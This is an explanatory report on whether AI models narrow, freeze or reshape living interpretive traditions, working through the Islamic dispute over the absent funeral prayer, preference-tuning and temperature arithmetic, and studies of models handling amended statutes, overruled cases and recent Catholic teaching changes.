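# AI as an interpreter of living traditions: whether it narrows, freezes or reshapes them

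## What a living interpretive tradition is, and how an AI model comes to speak for one

An interpretive tradition is a community's continuing practice of reading, disputing and applying shared texts or precedents. Islamic law, Jewish law and English common law are examples, as are philosophical lineages such as Aristotelianism. Members teach the next generation both the texts and the disagreements about what they require. Most large traditions contain schools, which are groups that share a method of interpretation and a body of rulings.

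Many people now ask about such traditions using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025), which tests several models on Islamic law, starts from the observation that many users already look for religious guidance this way. In this report, AI mediation means learning what a tradition holds from a model's answer instead of from a text, a teacher or a community.

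Observers disagree about how AI mediation affects traditions. Some expect it to narrow each tradition to one reading, and others expect it to freeze the readings at the model's training cutoff. Some worry mainly about the loss of learning from teachers. Others expect traditions to change in ways nobody planned, and still others think traditions will absorb AI as they absorbed print. Each view depends on an idea of what a healthy tradition looks like, and two accounts from the 1980s have shaped much of the discussion of that question.

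### Tradition as argument

In *After Virtue* (first published in 1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (2007) defines a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about the goods that make up the tradition. Brad Kallenberg explains each part of this definition in *The Master Argument of MacIntyre's After Virtue*. The argument is historically extended because the community outlives its members. Reformed Christians, for example, can tell one story that runs from Calvin's Geneva to their own congregation. It is socially embodied because people live it out together under an authoritative text or voice, and if the community disbands, the tradition lapses. It remains an argument because each generation has to apply the text afresh. The better-known wording, "an argument extended through time", comes from MacIntyre's sequel, *Whose Justice? Which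 Rationality?* (1988), which adds that the conflict is both with critics outside the tradition and among interpreters within it.

MacIntyre rejected a view he traced to Edmund Burke, which contrasts tradition with reason and stability with conflict. In a passage quoted in Waggish's blog post *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition*, he holds that vital traditions "embody continuities of conflict" and that a tradition which has become Burkean "is always dying or dead". He allows, however, that later views may be worse than earlier ones, and that some beliefs are so central that members could hardly drop them without dropping the whole tradition. He requires the present generation to correct its inheritance where it can and to leave its own work open to correction.

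Participants need not see themselves in this way. MacIntyre points out that Aristotle thought his own account replaced those of his predecessors, which people could then discard without loss. Likewise, a jurist who upholds a ruling will tend to think he is stating God's law, not adding to a conversation.

In *The Idea of an Anthropology of Islam*, an essay written in 1986, the anthropologist Talal Asad (2009) proposed treating Islam as a "discursive tradition", a body of discourse that instructs practitioners in the correct form and purpose of a practice. This discourse refers back to a past when the practice began, and forward to a future in which people may secure, modify or abandon it. On this account, a practice is Islamic because the tradition authorises it and someone, whether a scholar or an untutored parent, teaches it as such. Asad's colleagues had tended to define Islam either as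 a single blueprint for society or as whatever Muslims say it is. He argued that the second definition fails because everywhere some Muslims say that what other people take for Islam is not Islam at all.

Asad agrees with MacIntyre that argument is a normal part of a tradition, not a symptom of crisis. He adds power, which MacIntyre's definition leaves out. For Asad, orthodoxy is "a relationship of power to truth", and it exists wherever Muslims can require correct practices and exclude incorrect ones. He also makes the historical claim that widespread homogeneity comes from the communication techniques of modern industrial societies, not from tradition itself. This bears directly on AI, but the essay offers no measurements for it, so it is better treated as a hypothesis. Asad closes by arguing that nobody can give a universally acceptable account of a living tradition, since everyone who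 describes one stands in some relation to it.

### One report, two rulings

For example, one question in fiqh, the human working out of Islamic religious rulings, is whether the law prescribes a funeral prayer for someone who died elsewhere, when the body is not there. The four main Sunni schools of law (each one a madhhab) divide evenly on this question, which is in Atif and colleagues' test set. Hanafis and Malikis say no, while Shafi'is and Hanbalis say yes.

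Both sides start from an event that neither disputes. The Negus, the Ethiopian king who had sheltered Muslim refugees from Mecca, died in his own country. The Prophet announced the death the same day, led people out to the prayer ground, lined them up in rows and said "God is greatest" four times, as in a funeral prayer.

Those who say no treat the event as an exception. Ibn Battal, a Maliki scholar whom a Malaysian fatwa quotes at length, argued that many of the Prophet's companions died in distant places, yet neither he nor the Muslims after him offered such a prayer for them. The funeral prayer is also a communal duty, which the people at the place of death fulfil for everyone else, and the Negus had no Muslims around him to do it. Among Hanafis, Umm Hamza, answering a questioner on IslamQA.org, adds that the body's presence is a condition of the prayer, and passes on a suggestion that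 the word *salah* in the report means only that the Prophet made a supplication. SeekersGuidance's *Is the Funeral Prayer On One Who Is Absent (Janazat ul-Ghaib) Valid?* gives another Hanafi explanation, that the dead man came before the Prophet in some special way and so was not absent.

Those who say yes reply that the Prophet's acts are an example to all Muslims unless evidence shows otherwise, and that anyone who claims a special privilege has to prove it. In a passage quoted by the fatwa website Islam Q&A, the Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi wrote that the report is authentic and that his opponents "do not have any valid answer to that".

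The two sides disagree about what to infer from the Prophet's later silence, so more facts about the Negus would probably not settle the dispute. One side counts the silence as evidence that the act was exceptional, while the other does not think it is enough to set aside a clear precedent.

The schools also don't divide neatly into two for and two against. Islam Q&A reports a second view from Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, that the absent prayer should not be performed if someone has already prayed over the dead person. Ibn Taymiyya favoured this view in the fourteenth century, and some modern scholars still do. The two schools that accept the prayer also differ. According to SeekersGuidance, Hanbalis permit it and Shafi'is recommend it. A short answer is most likely to leave out a minority reading like Ahmad's second view, which fewer people hold but the tradition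 counts as legitimate.

### How a reading changes

The schools have held these positions for centuries, yet the law around them still changes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Malaysia's Movement Control Order closed mosques to congregational prayer, and a worshipper asked whether he could pray in absentia for people who had died during the closure. The existing dispute was about people who die far away, but these dead might be only a few streets from a mourner who had to stay indoors.

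The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office responded in *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 484* with a fatwa, a qualified scholar's answer to a particular questioner. It set out both readings of the Negus report and sided with the Shafi'is. It then cited the jurist Zainuddin al-Malibari, who had allowed people kept away by confinement or illness to perform the absent prayer. The office reasoned that a lockdown is the same kind of impediment. It also offered the alternative of praying at the grave once the order ended. Al-Nawawi had listed six opinions on how long after a burial this is possible. One sets a limit of three days. Another, an opinion his school had marked as weak, would allow prayers today at the graves of the Prophet's companions.

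A ruling like this is a proposal. A Hanafi can reject its premise, and a Shafi'i could accept the premise but object that a healthy person under a public order is neither a prisoner nor a patient. Whether the ruling lasts depends on whether other jurists cite it and worshippers act on it. MacIntyre's account includes the same step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, people who reinterpret part of their inheritance have to ask the rest of their community to assess the change.

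Some communities have a formal procedure for that assessment. Kallenberg's example is the doctrine of the Trinity, which the Cappadocian fathers, a group of fourth-century theologians, worked out using ideas from Platonism. The council at Constantinople adopted it in 381, and debate moved on to the next problem. Sunni law and halakhah (Jewish religious law) have no such council. In *Taking Precedent Seriously*, Mark Washofsky explains that halakhic authorities defer to established understandings of the texts and innovate by finding new interpretations and applications of them. Elsewhere he compares such an authority to a judge. No external method can certify the authority's answer as correct, but he speaks from within a community of practitioners, which limits what he can say.

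### Transmission

Changes last only if somebody hands them on. In transmission, teachers pass students texts, judgment and permission to teach, and each of the three legal traditions has its own arrangements for this.

The oldest device in Islam is the *isnad*, the list of transmitters that precedes a report about the Prophet. In al-Bukhari's ninth-century collection, the isnad for one version of the Negus report runs from al-Bukhari's teacher back through Malik ibn Anas, Ibn Shihab and Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab to Abu Hurayra, a companion of the Prophet. Malik founded the Maliki school, which declines to generalise from the report even though he transmitted it. In another version, which the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office quotes in a separate answer, the companion Jabir recalls standing in the second or third row. Scholars extended the principle of person-to-person transmission to books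 and legal training. A teacher gives a student an *ijaza*, a licence to teach a particular text or, at a higher level, to issue fatwas.

Judaism has *semikhah*, or ordination. In antiquity, one ordained teacher conferred it on the next, in a line that the rabbis traced back to Moses. That line broke, and ordination today is closer to a certificate that the holder may decide questions of law. Judaism also has *shimush*, the practice of attending a scholar while he deals with real questions, which the Talmud ranks above study.

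The common law relies on precedent, which Washofsky defines as "deciding disputed questions on the basis of earlier decisions" and regards as a feature of every legal system. A judge may follow an earlier case or distinguish it by finding a difference in the facts that makes it inapplicable. Novices learn much of this skill by watching. In England, would-be barristers still spend a period of pupillage under an experienced barrister before practising alone.

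In all three, the person who answers a question has a known teacher and colleagues who can object. These relationships may matter for reasons beyond passing on information.

### How a model forms an answer

A language model has no teacher in this sense. It is a program that predicts text, and several parties influence its answer to the question about the absent funeral prayer.

The developer first gathers a very large body of writing and cuts it into short pieces called tokens. Training then adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next. The weights capture which words tend to follow which in a given language and context, rather than storing a separate entry for each school. If most of the English text on the question treats the prayer as permitted, the model becomes more likely to answer that it is, whatever the balance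 of opinion among jurists. Naming a school in the question changes the probabilities, and asking in Turkish (the language of a mostly Hanafi country) or in Malay (the language of a mostly Shafi'i one) quite possibly does too.

The model then has to turn probabilities into words. Suppose, as a great simplification, that it gives 0.6 to an answer that permits the prayer and 0.4 to one that rejects it. A setting called temperature, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1, 40 answers in 100 reject the prayer. At *T* = 0.5, about 31 do, and as *T* approaches zero, the number falls to zero. Users may therefore see only answers that permit the prayer, even though the model gave rejection a probability of 0.4. A longer answer can report both positions, and whether it does depends largely on the later stages.

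A model's training data includes nothing written after a date called the training cutoff. A model with a 2019 cutoff might reproduce al-Malibari's line about confinement, but its training data could not include the Malaysian office's later use of that line.

The developer next tunes the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is the score. The developer then adjusts the main model toward answers that score well. Raters' preferences for definite or balanced answers therefore influence whether the model gives a short ruling from one school or surveys all four. A rater without training in fiqh can more easily judge the tone of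 an answer about the Negus than its accuracy.

The operator, meaning the company or institution that builds a product on the model, can add instructions that the user never sees. One of Atif and colleagues' test prompts illustrates how much such instructions can determine. It tells the model to act as an Islamic scholar who answers according to a single school, with a blank for the school's name, and asks for a straightforward ruling without proofs from the Qur'an or the Prophet's example. A model that complied would give a Hanafi "no" or a Shafi'i "yes", and the user would not learn that there was a report about the Negus.

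Many products also use retrieval, which fetches documents when a question is asked and has the model answer from them. This gets around the cutoff, since a search can find a fatwa from last week, but it also makes the answer depend on which documents the search ranks first. The SeekersGuidance page would supply Hanafi reasoning and the Mufti's Office a Shafi'i ruling, while Islam Q&A would also include the middle view. Atif and colleagues note that retrieval doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because models sometimes invent content even when given documents.

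By Asad's definition, everyone who makes these choices helps decide what counts as correct practice, even if none of them belongs to the tradition. The user sees only the finished answer and usually cannot tell whether the training text, the raters, the operator or the search engine swayed it.

### Homogenization, freezing and reshaping

People who worry about AI and tradition often run together three effects that can occur separately.

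Homogenization is a fall in the number of readings that people meet or hold, or in how evenly those readings are distributed. One simple measure is the effective number of readings, which is 1 divided by the sum of each reading's squared share. If half of a population permits the absent prayer and half rejects it, the figure is 2. If the split becomes 90–10, it drops to about 1.2, although both readings still exist. If AI answers gradually brought most Hanafis round to the Shafi'i position, which is an old one, while Shafi'i jurists kept extending it to new cases as they did in the pandemic, the tradition would become more uniform but would still be developing.

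A tradition freezes when its readings change more slowly or stop changing. Suppose every model reports all four schools accurately and in fair proportion, and people are satisfied and stop bringing new cases to muftis. The effective number of readings stays at 2, but nobody issues a new ruling when the next epidemic comes. Freezing is different from stability, because a school can repeat its answer on the Negus for a thousand years and still decide other questions every week.

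Reshaping is change that AI mediation causes, toward readings or ways of choosing among readings that members would not otherwise have reached. For instance, models might tend to present the absent prayer as a matter of personal comfort, something to do if it helps with grief, although none of the four schools reasons that way. If some worshippers adopted this reasoning while the others kept to their schools, there would be more readings and faster change, so the tradition would be reshaped without being homogenized or frozen.

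The effects can also combine, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A survey that found less variety among believers wouldn't show whether jurists were still producing new rulings. Reshaping is probably the hardest to identify, because it depends on a claim about causes. If AI answers tended to favor compromise, and this made Ahmad's second view the majority reading, an observer could call that reshaping or the late success of a position that Ibn Taymiyya defended seven centuries ago.

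## The view that AI narrows a tradition to its majority reading

On this view, more and more people who ask AI about a tradition get the same reading, and they stop seeing the others even though no one has refuted them. The computer scientist Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad (2026) makes this argument about Islamic law in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*. Jurists expect disagreement and often find it productive, but most chatbot developers aim for a single fluent, coherent response. Ahmad argues that this tends to turn legitimate disagreement into "an apparent consensus". Over time, people may take one opinion for the norm and never learn that equally authoritative ones exist.

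Ahmad also worries about how models convey doubt. Classical jurists separated definitive from presumptive evidence and attached caveats to their conclusions. A model's user can't tell whether an answer is uncertain because the training data was thin or because the schools disagree. An invented ruling can look as authoritative as a well-established minority reading, so even a user who comes across the minority reading may not know how much weight to give it. Ahmad bases these concerns on a survey of existing chatbots and on how such systems work. He does not measure the chatbots' answers, and he presents the narrowing as a risk.

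*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues more generally that predicting the next word favors likely continuations and smooths over outliers, which pulls answers toward the center of the model's training text. They say this center is skewed toward English-speaking and wealthy populations, who wrote so much of the text. People then absorb the models' wording and framing into their own writing, some of which becomes training data for later models. Audrey Tang, a former government minister in Taiwan, also worries about mainstream models "flattening" beliefs, and would like people to be able to customize the models they use and to have smaller ones as well.

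### A weighted average

Critics of narrowing often quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson pressed him on whose morality ChatGPT follows. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Altman replied that it should "reflect that weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view". Moments earlier, he had said "I don't want to say average" and had spoken of the collective moral view of ChatGPT's users. Earlier in the interview he had distinguished the model's default behavior, when a user gives no instructions, from users' freedom to customize it. He later added that people should have space for quite different moral views.

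In an Associated Press story that The New Indian Express carried in October 2026, two scholars objected to this way of thinking. Webb Keane, an anthropologist, argues that it treats religion as a rule book from which a company can extract principles. This suits some scriptural faiths but distorts those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, accepts that living traditions absorb ideas from outside, but says they do so organically, whereas AI often "just throws it all together". He has the same worry about Anthropic, which says it does not want to align its Claude models with any one tradition and is looking for "accumulated thinking" on good character.

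An average is also hard to define for a dispute between schools. There is no midpoint between holding that the law prescribes the absent funeral prayer and holding that it does not, so a model that aims for the middle will give either the most common answer or a blend that no school teaches. The average also depends on whose views are counted. Altman meant ChatGPT's users for now and humanity eventually, and most people in either group have no part in the dispute between Hanafis and Shafi'is. But he was discussing how ChatGPT should handle moral questions, and a model could follow an average there and still report accurately what each school holds.

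He has since warned against treating models as religious authorities, which he called "a real safety issue" in October 2026 (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Warns Against Giving AI 'Religious Force'*, 2026). But even without such reverence, someone who thinks of a chatbot as a reference book can come away believing that the majority reading is simply what the tradition holds.

### From many readings to one answer

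Suppose the teachers in a tradition hold three readings of some point, A, B and C, in shares of 60, 25 and 15 percent. The shares in the text a developer collects may be quite different. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) traces the loss of diversity first to this archive, which underrepresents or misrepresents some populations. A school that teaches mostly by word of mouth, or publishes in a language with little presence online, will supply less text than its size suggests. If B and C are taught in such schools, the shares in the text might be 80, 15 and 5 percent. The text could also favor C, if the people who hold C run the largest website.

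Training on this text need not narrow it further. The training objective penalizes a model for straying in either direction from the frequencies in its text, so an ideal predictor would still give C about 5 times in 100. Sourati and colleagues described the loss in 2025 as inherent in next-word prediction, which seems too strong. In the version published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) wrote more carefully that the training process amplifies biases already in the text. Actual models do fall short of the ideal predictor. Rios-Sialer notes that generative models usually fail to capture the full diversity of even good data. A low temperature setting removes still more of the rare answers.

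The format of the exchange also matters, because each asker sees only one reading unless the answer lists several. Students of a human teacher tend to hear only one reading too, but they know whose it is, and another teacher nearby may give a different one.

Tuning on human preferences can have a much larger effect. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the model that standard tuning would produce if it reached its optimum. The probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

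π_ref(*y*) × *p*(*y*)^(1/β)

where π_ref(*y*) is the probability before tuning, *p*(*y*) is the share of raters who like that answer best, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. With β at 0.1, a preference of 80 percent to 20 among raters becomes 99.9999 percent to 0.0001.

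Suppose raters prefer answers giving A, B and C in the same 60–25–15 shares, and the untuned model was equally likely to give each. At a β of 0.1, the tuned model would give A about 99.98 percent of the time, B about once in 6,300 answers and C about once in a million. Real tuning may stop well before this optimum, and raters' preferences may not fit the simple model behind the formula.

The formula applies to whatever raters are comparing. If 60 percent of them liked an answer that set out all three readings, the same arithmetic would make almost every answer a survey of the schools. If raters judge mainly by tone, as outsiders to the tradition may, tuning would mostly amplify their taste in tone. Tuning therefore narrows a tradition only where raters' preferences depend on the reading, or where raters like a short, definite ruling and the model already leans toward A.

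Developers have some reason to favor the majority. Slocum and colleagues propose a method that can keep answers in proportion to raters' preferences, but they got the best results partway between that and standard tuning. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in their data, and one reason for the result may be that some of this disagreement was error, which overweighting the majority filters out. A dispute between schools is not this kind of error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that raters' disagreement can reflect a real plurality of values. It adds that a method can take account of diverse raters and still fail to be plural if it selects one acceptable answer and drops the rest.

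This would matter less if every community had its own model. Ahmad lists well over a dozen Islamic chatbots, but at least two, QuranGPT and MyQuran.online, run on OpenAI's models, and several others disclose little or nothing about what they use. The number of chatbots is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent sources. Altman told Carlson that he worries most about "very small decisions" in how a model behaves, because it talks to hundreds of millions of people.

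Akbar, Hussain and colleagues had participants in Australia and the United Kingdom put Islamic questions to six AI systems (*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, 2026). The answers from the two countries mostly agreed in substance, although the references differed. This is weak evidence of narrowing because many of the questions, such as what the Qur'an teaches about patience, do not divide the schools. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) suggests that models from different developers may lean toward different schools, in which case competition between them would preserve some variety.

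### Variety within and between communities

The effective number of readings can show how large the narrowing might be. Here it is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each reading's share. It equals 3 when three readings are equally common, and it gives rare readings more weight than the measure based on squared shares, which also equals 3 in that case.

If every asker picks a teacher at random, 60 percent hear A, 25 percent hear B and 15 percent hear C, and the effective number is about 2.55. If half of the askers switch to a model that always gives A and the rest still pick teachers at random, A's share rises to 50 + 30 = 80 percent, while B's falls to 12.5 and C's to 7.5. The effective number drops to about 1.88. If only a tenth of askers switched, it would be about 2.44.

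These figures describe the readings people hear, which they may or may not adopt. The teachers still hold all three readings. But if the next generation of teachers held the readings in these new shares, and half of the people with questions again used the model, A would reach 90 percent and the effective number of readings would fall to about 1.48.

The result depends heavily on which reading the model gives. If it always gave C, the shares would become 30, 12.5 and 57.5 percent, and the effective number would stay at about 2.56. The tradition would have a new majority reading but about as much variety as before. The narrowing argument therefore holds only if the reading the model gives most often is the one most teachers already hold, which is not always the best-documented one.

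The effective number also depends on where it is measured. In a district where everyone holds C, it is 1. If half the residents start using the model that gives A, it rises to 2, and people there meet a rival reading, perhaps for the first time. Suppose this district is one of three of equal size, and that everyone in the second holds A and everyone in the third holds B. The effective number for the whole tradition is then the figure for a typical district (the geometric mean of the three) multiplied by a measure of how much the districts differ.

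| Situation | Within a typical district | Between districts | Whole tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Half use a model that always gives A | 1.59 | 1.5 | 2.38 |
| Half use a model that gives A, B and C equally often | 2.38 | 1.26 | 3 |

The model that always gives A increases variety within the typical district but reduces it across the tradition. A survey in the C district would therefore show AI widening the range of readings, while a national survey would show AI narrowing it. The even-handed model preserves all the variety across the tradition, but it makes the districts more alike than the biased model does. Any source that many communities share will reduce the differences between them, even if it is perfectly fair.

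Whether this is a loss depends on what people value in a tradition. If a tradition is an argument, as MacIntyre holds, the people in the C district have gained something, because they now have someone to argue with. But a minority reading may also need a place where it is the norm, where children grow up with it and jurists keep extending it to new cases. A reading held by a sixth of the people everywhere could be more fragile than one held by everybody in a single town. Uniformity can also be useful, as Sourati and colleagues grant when they say that some standardization can ease coordination, and common-law courts generally want the same facts to lead to the same result.

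### Asking for a school by name

The main reply to the narrowing view is that users can ask for a reading other than the default, such as the Maliki ruling on the absent funeral prayer. Atif and colleagues' test set measures whether models can answer within a named school.

This works for someone who knows the schools. The model's default hardly affects an observant Hanafi in Lahore, for example. She knows which school she follows and that others may differ, models have plenty of Hanafi writing to learn from, and a local imam can tell her if an answer sounds odd.

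A recent convert, by contrast, may not know that the schools disagree. If he types "Can I pray for my grandmother, who died abroad?" and gets a fluent yes or no, he has no reason to ask further. Learning a tradition includes learning that its schools disagree. People who don't know this often have no teacher, and they probably also rely most on chatbots.

Even a well-informed request may return only the majority view within a school. Someone who asks for the Hanbali position will probably get the school's standard ruling and not Ahmad ibn Hanbal's second view. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which models told to take a group's viewpoint gave only the group's average view or an outsider's stereotype of it. When one model was asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, its answer began with the remark that it might not be able to see the US–Mexican border. Models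 may do better with schools of law, because reporting a written ruling is easier than imitating a person.

Tuning could also weaken a model's ability to switch between opposing values. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models toward one side on questions about everyday decisions, each with two options that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. At the start, the models could readily argue either side on request. As training went on, they chose the trained side almost every time by default, and increasingly did so even when explicitly told to take the other. This also happened on topics left out of the training. When the models answered in their own words, the ability to switch lasted longer but eventually declined too.

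The models had largely lost the ability to recognize which option expressed the requested view, and most of their failures did not look like refusals. A model with the same problem in fiqh might give a Shafi'i ruling and label it Maliki, and someone who relied on the label would not notice. The damage was largely reversible, at least in the Llama model that the researchers tried to repair. A small amount of extra training on recognizing both views raised its success rate at switching views from near zero to over 90 percent, while its default view stayed mostly the same.

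Dierking and colleagues made their training one-sided on purpose, and they say it does not represent commercial models, which developers tune for many aims at once. No developer is known to train a model against the Malikis. The experiment shows that such training can stop a model from giving a school's reading even when a user asks for it by name, and that a developer who checks only the default answers would miss this failure.

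Another way to avoid the problem is to build each chatbot for a single school. Ahmad describes WisQu, a chatbot for Shia Muslims, and expects more such tools from Sunni, Sufi and Salafi communities. A convert who installs one gets his community's reading without needing to know that others exist. This would keep communities distinct but do little to preserve variety within each of them. Ahmad also fears that believers could retreat into echo chambers and that sectarian divides could deepen.

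## The view that AI fixes a tradition at the date of training

A chatbot built for a single school could report that school's rulings faithfully and still be years out of date. Ahmet Dag, a philosopher of religion at Bursa Uludag University, told TRT World that AI commentaries on religious texts could become "rigid, dogmatic, and overly authoritative". He blames the algorithmic nature of AI in general, but people who fear that AI will freeze a tradition usually point to one of two more specific problems.

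The cutoff problem is that a model has not learned of any ruling issued after its training cutoff. The weighting problem is that even a model trained last week has learned mostly from older text, which contains far more about a position people have discussed for centuries than about one an authority adopted recently. Retrieval and new releases greatly reduce the cutoff problem but do much less to reduce the weighting problem.

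### 200 documents against 50,000

Suppose the authorities in a tradition have replaced an old reading with a new one, but the training text contains 50,000 documents giving the old reading and 200 giving the new one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the new reading about once in 251 answers. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds, it would do so about once in 62,500 answers.

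A later release of the model hardly changes this. Even if supporters of the new reading publish 2,000 documents a year and nobody publishes anything more for the old one, the new reading will take about 25 years to match the old one in number of documents. A developer could count each document supporting the new reading 250 times during training, but would first have to identify those documents.

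Putting a date in the question may help more. Suppose that 300 of the 50,000 documents with the old reading were written after the change, because some people kept repeating what they had learned. If the model can tell recent text from old, starting the question with "As of 2026" narrows the comparison to 200 documents with the new reading and 300 with the old. The chance of getting the new reading then rises from 0.4 percent to 40 percent.

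Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found something like this weighting problem in four small open models. They collected 8,746 cases in which one person had succeeded another in a role such as head of state or chief executive. When a model could produce the newer name, it ranked the older one higher by default in only 4 to 10 percent of cases. Adding a date to the question brought out the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of the cases where the older one had ranked higher.

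Hossain and colleagues suspect that older facts prevail over newer ones because they appear more often in the training text, but they tested this only indirectly. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) supports their explanation, finding that when existing models were trained on further text, an entity's frequency was the best predictor of whether a model learned and retained updated knowledge about it. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns, and that when a fact appears in training may also matter.

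Counting documents is also crude, because a single text saying that a new paragraph replaces an old one provides information that no number of copies of the old paragraph can. The 200-to-50,000 comparison probably gets the direction of the effect right but exaggerates its size, at least for clearly announced changes.

### Superseded statutes and overruled cases

Legal records show when a statute changed or a court overruled a precedent, so researchers can measure how models handle outdated law. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, had a model draft questions about German statutes and kept the 312 that legal experts approved. For 115 of them, the right answer depends on an amendment that took effect after November 1, 2024, later than the training data of the two models they tested. In one of these questions, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to his landlord's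 notice of termination. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since January 2025.

Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40 percent of these questions. Many of them have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would do about as well, and the model's reasoning was never fully correct. It never declined to answer, although it was instructed to do so when it lacked information. Web search raised its score only to 47 percent. The score reached 83 percent when the researchers supplied statutes from a curated collection, filtered to the versions in force on the date in the question. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 24 to 63 percent with web search, a larger gain, but it too did best with the curated collection.

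The other 197 questions concern past events to which an older version of the law applies, so a chatbot that always relied on the newest text would get them wrong. With web search, models did markedly better on events since late 2014 than on earlier ones. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search tools that favor recent content.

Case law is harder, because an overruled decision stays in the books with its wording unchanged. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, compiled 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later one explicitly overruled the earlier. They gave five models the full text of the later opinion and asked what it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 71 percent, while the other three were right at most a third of the time. Given the names of both cases and asked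 whether the later had overruled the earlier, GPT-5 wrongly answered no for 55 of the 236 pairs.

The study tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may well read opinions better. But the text given to the models contained the answer, so neither the training cutoff nor a poor search can explain the errors. The study also complicates the idea that AI favors the past. GPT-5 was right on 82 percent of the overrulings since 1954 but on only 35 percent of those before 1882, a group of just 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues point out that the training data is heavy with modern legal text. If they are right, the weighting problem biases a model toward the period that left the most text, which in some traditions is a recent one.

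Retrieval can also return both the old reading and the new one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tests the memory of AI agents with artificial updates to facts. In that test, 74 questions had both an outdated and a current answer on file. A model answered 11 of them correctly when given the whole file, and 71 when given only the current statement. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents can also lead a model to answer wrongly when it would have been right without them.

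### Two Catholic changes

The Catholic Church dates changes to its teaching about as precisely as a legislature dates changes to its laws. Before 2018, paragraph 2267 of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, allowed the death penalty where it was the only practicable way to defend people's lives, but said such cases were very rare, if they existed at all. The Vatican's *New revision of number 2267 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church* (2018) replaced this with a paragraph, approved by Pope Francis, that calls the penalty "inadmissible". The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith described the change in a letter to the bishops (2018) as an authentic development that does not contradict earlier teaching.

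The models people use today have cutoffs long after 2018, so a wrong answer about the death penalty would point to the weighting problem. Centuries of Catholic writing defend the state's right to execute. Old copies of the Catechism still contain the former paragraph, and even the Congregation's letter quotes it. Current chatbots probably answer correctly, because the revision made news around the world and must have generated far more than 200 documents. A change by a regional council of jurists would be a harder test.

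The second change came on 25 May 2026, when the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on doctrine). In it, Pope Leo XIV wrote that just war theory "is now outdated", while upholding a right to self-defense "in the strictest sense". The theory, which goes back to Augustine in the fifth century, sets conditions under which a country may go to war. Shortly before, Bishop James Massa had stated for the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops that the Church had taught it "for over a thousand years". A model trained that spring, before the encyclical, would give Massa's answer without mentioning the change.

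A chatbot that retrieves recent news could make a different mistake. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Spurning just war, Pope Leo ends Catholic 'permission slip' for conflicts*, reported that the pope had repudiated just war teaching. A chatbot that ranked this story first might tell a Catholic soldier that the Church no longer teaches just war theory.

In *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, the moral theologian Tobias Winright (2026) argues that he did not. Winright reads the encyclical's words about self-defense as pointing to paragraph 2309 of the Catechism, which lists the traditional just war criteria as strict conditions for legitimate defense. He adds that the encyclical applies several of these criteria to autonomous weapons. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who helped to present the encyclical, said in a Catholic News Service interview carried by The Dialog that Leo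 was joining a conversation already under way in Church documents. An article from the Catholic organization Word on Fire, *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory*, describes Leo's position as a distinct step away from almost two millennia of Church history and says that Catholics with concerns are obliged to express them. A correct answer today has to include this disagreement over what the pope changed.

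| System | What it needs on the death penalty | What it needs on just war |
|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | Enough text from after August 2018 to learn that the new paragraph replaced the old one | Text from after May 2026, including the debate; failing that, a warning that its answer may be out of date |
| Model with retrieval | A search that finds the 2018 text, and a way to recognize older copies as superseded | The encyclical, paragraph 2309 and commentators who disagree, as well as the news reports |
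| Curated system | A dated record of the replacement, with the old paragraph kept for questions about the past | An editor's note that the encyclical bears on paragraph 2309 without replacing it, and that theologians dispute how far |

The change on the death penalty is easy to record because one numbered paragraph replaced another, but on just war two texts both still stand, and someone has to judge how they relate.

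Common-law publishers already pay for this sort of judgment. According to *Validate Your Authority* (2026), services such as Shepard's and KeyCite employ teams of legal editors who track whether later courts have overruled, criticized or distinguished each case. *NitiBench+* (2026) concludes that repealed provisions must also remain searchable, after finding that half of the 156,650 Thai court decisions it audited cite law that has since changed.

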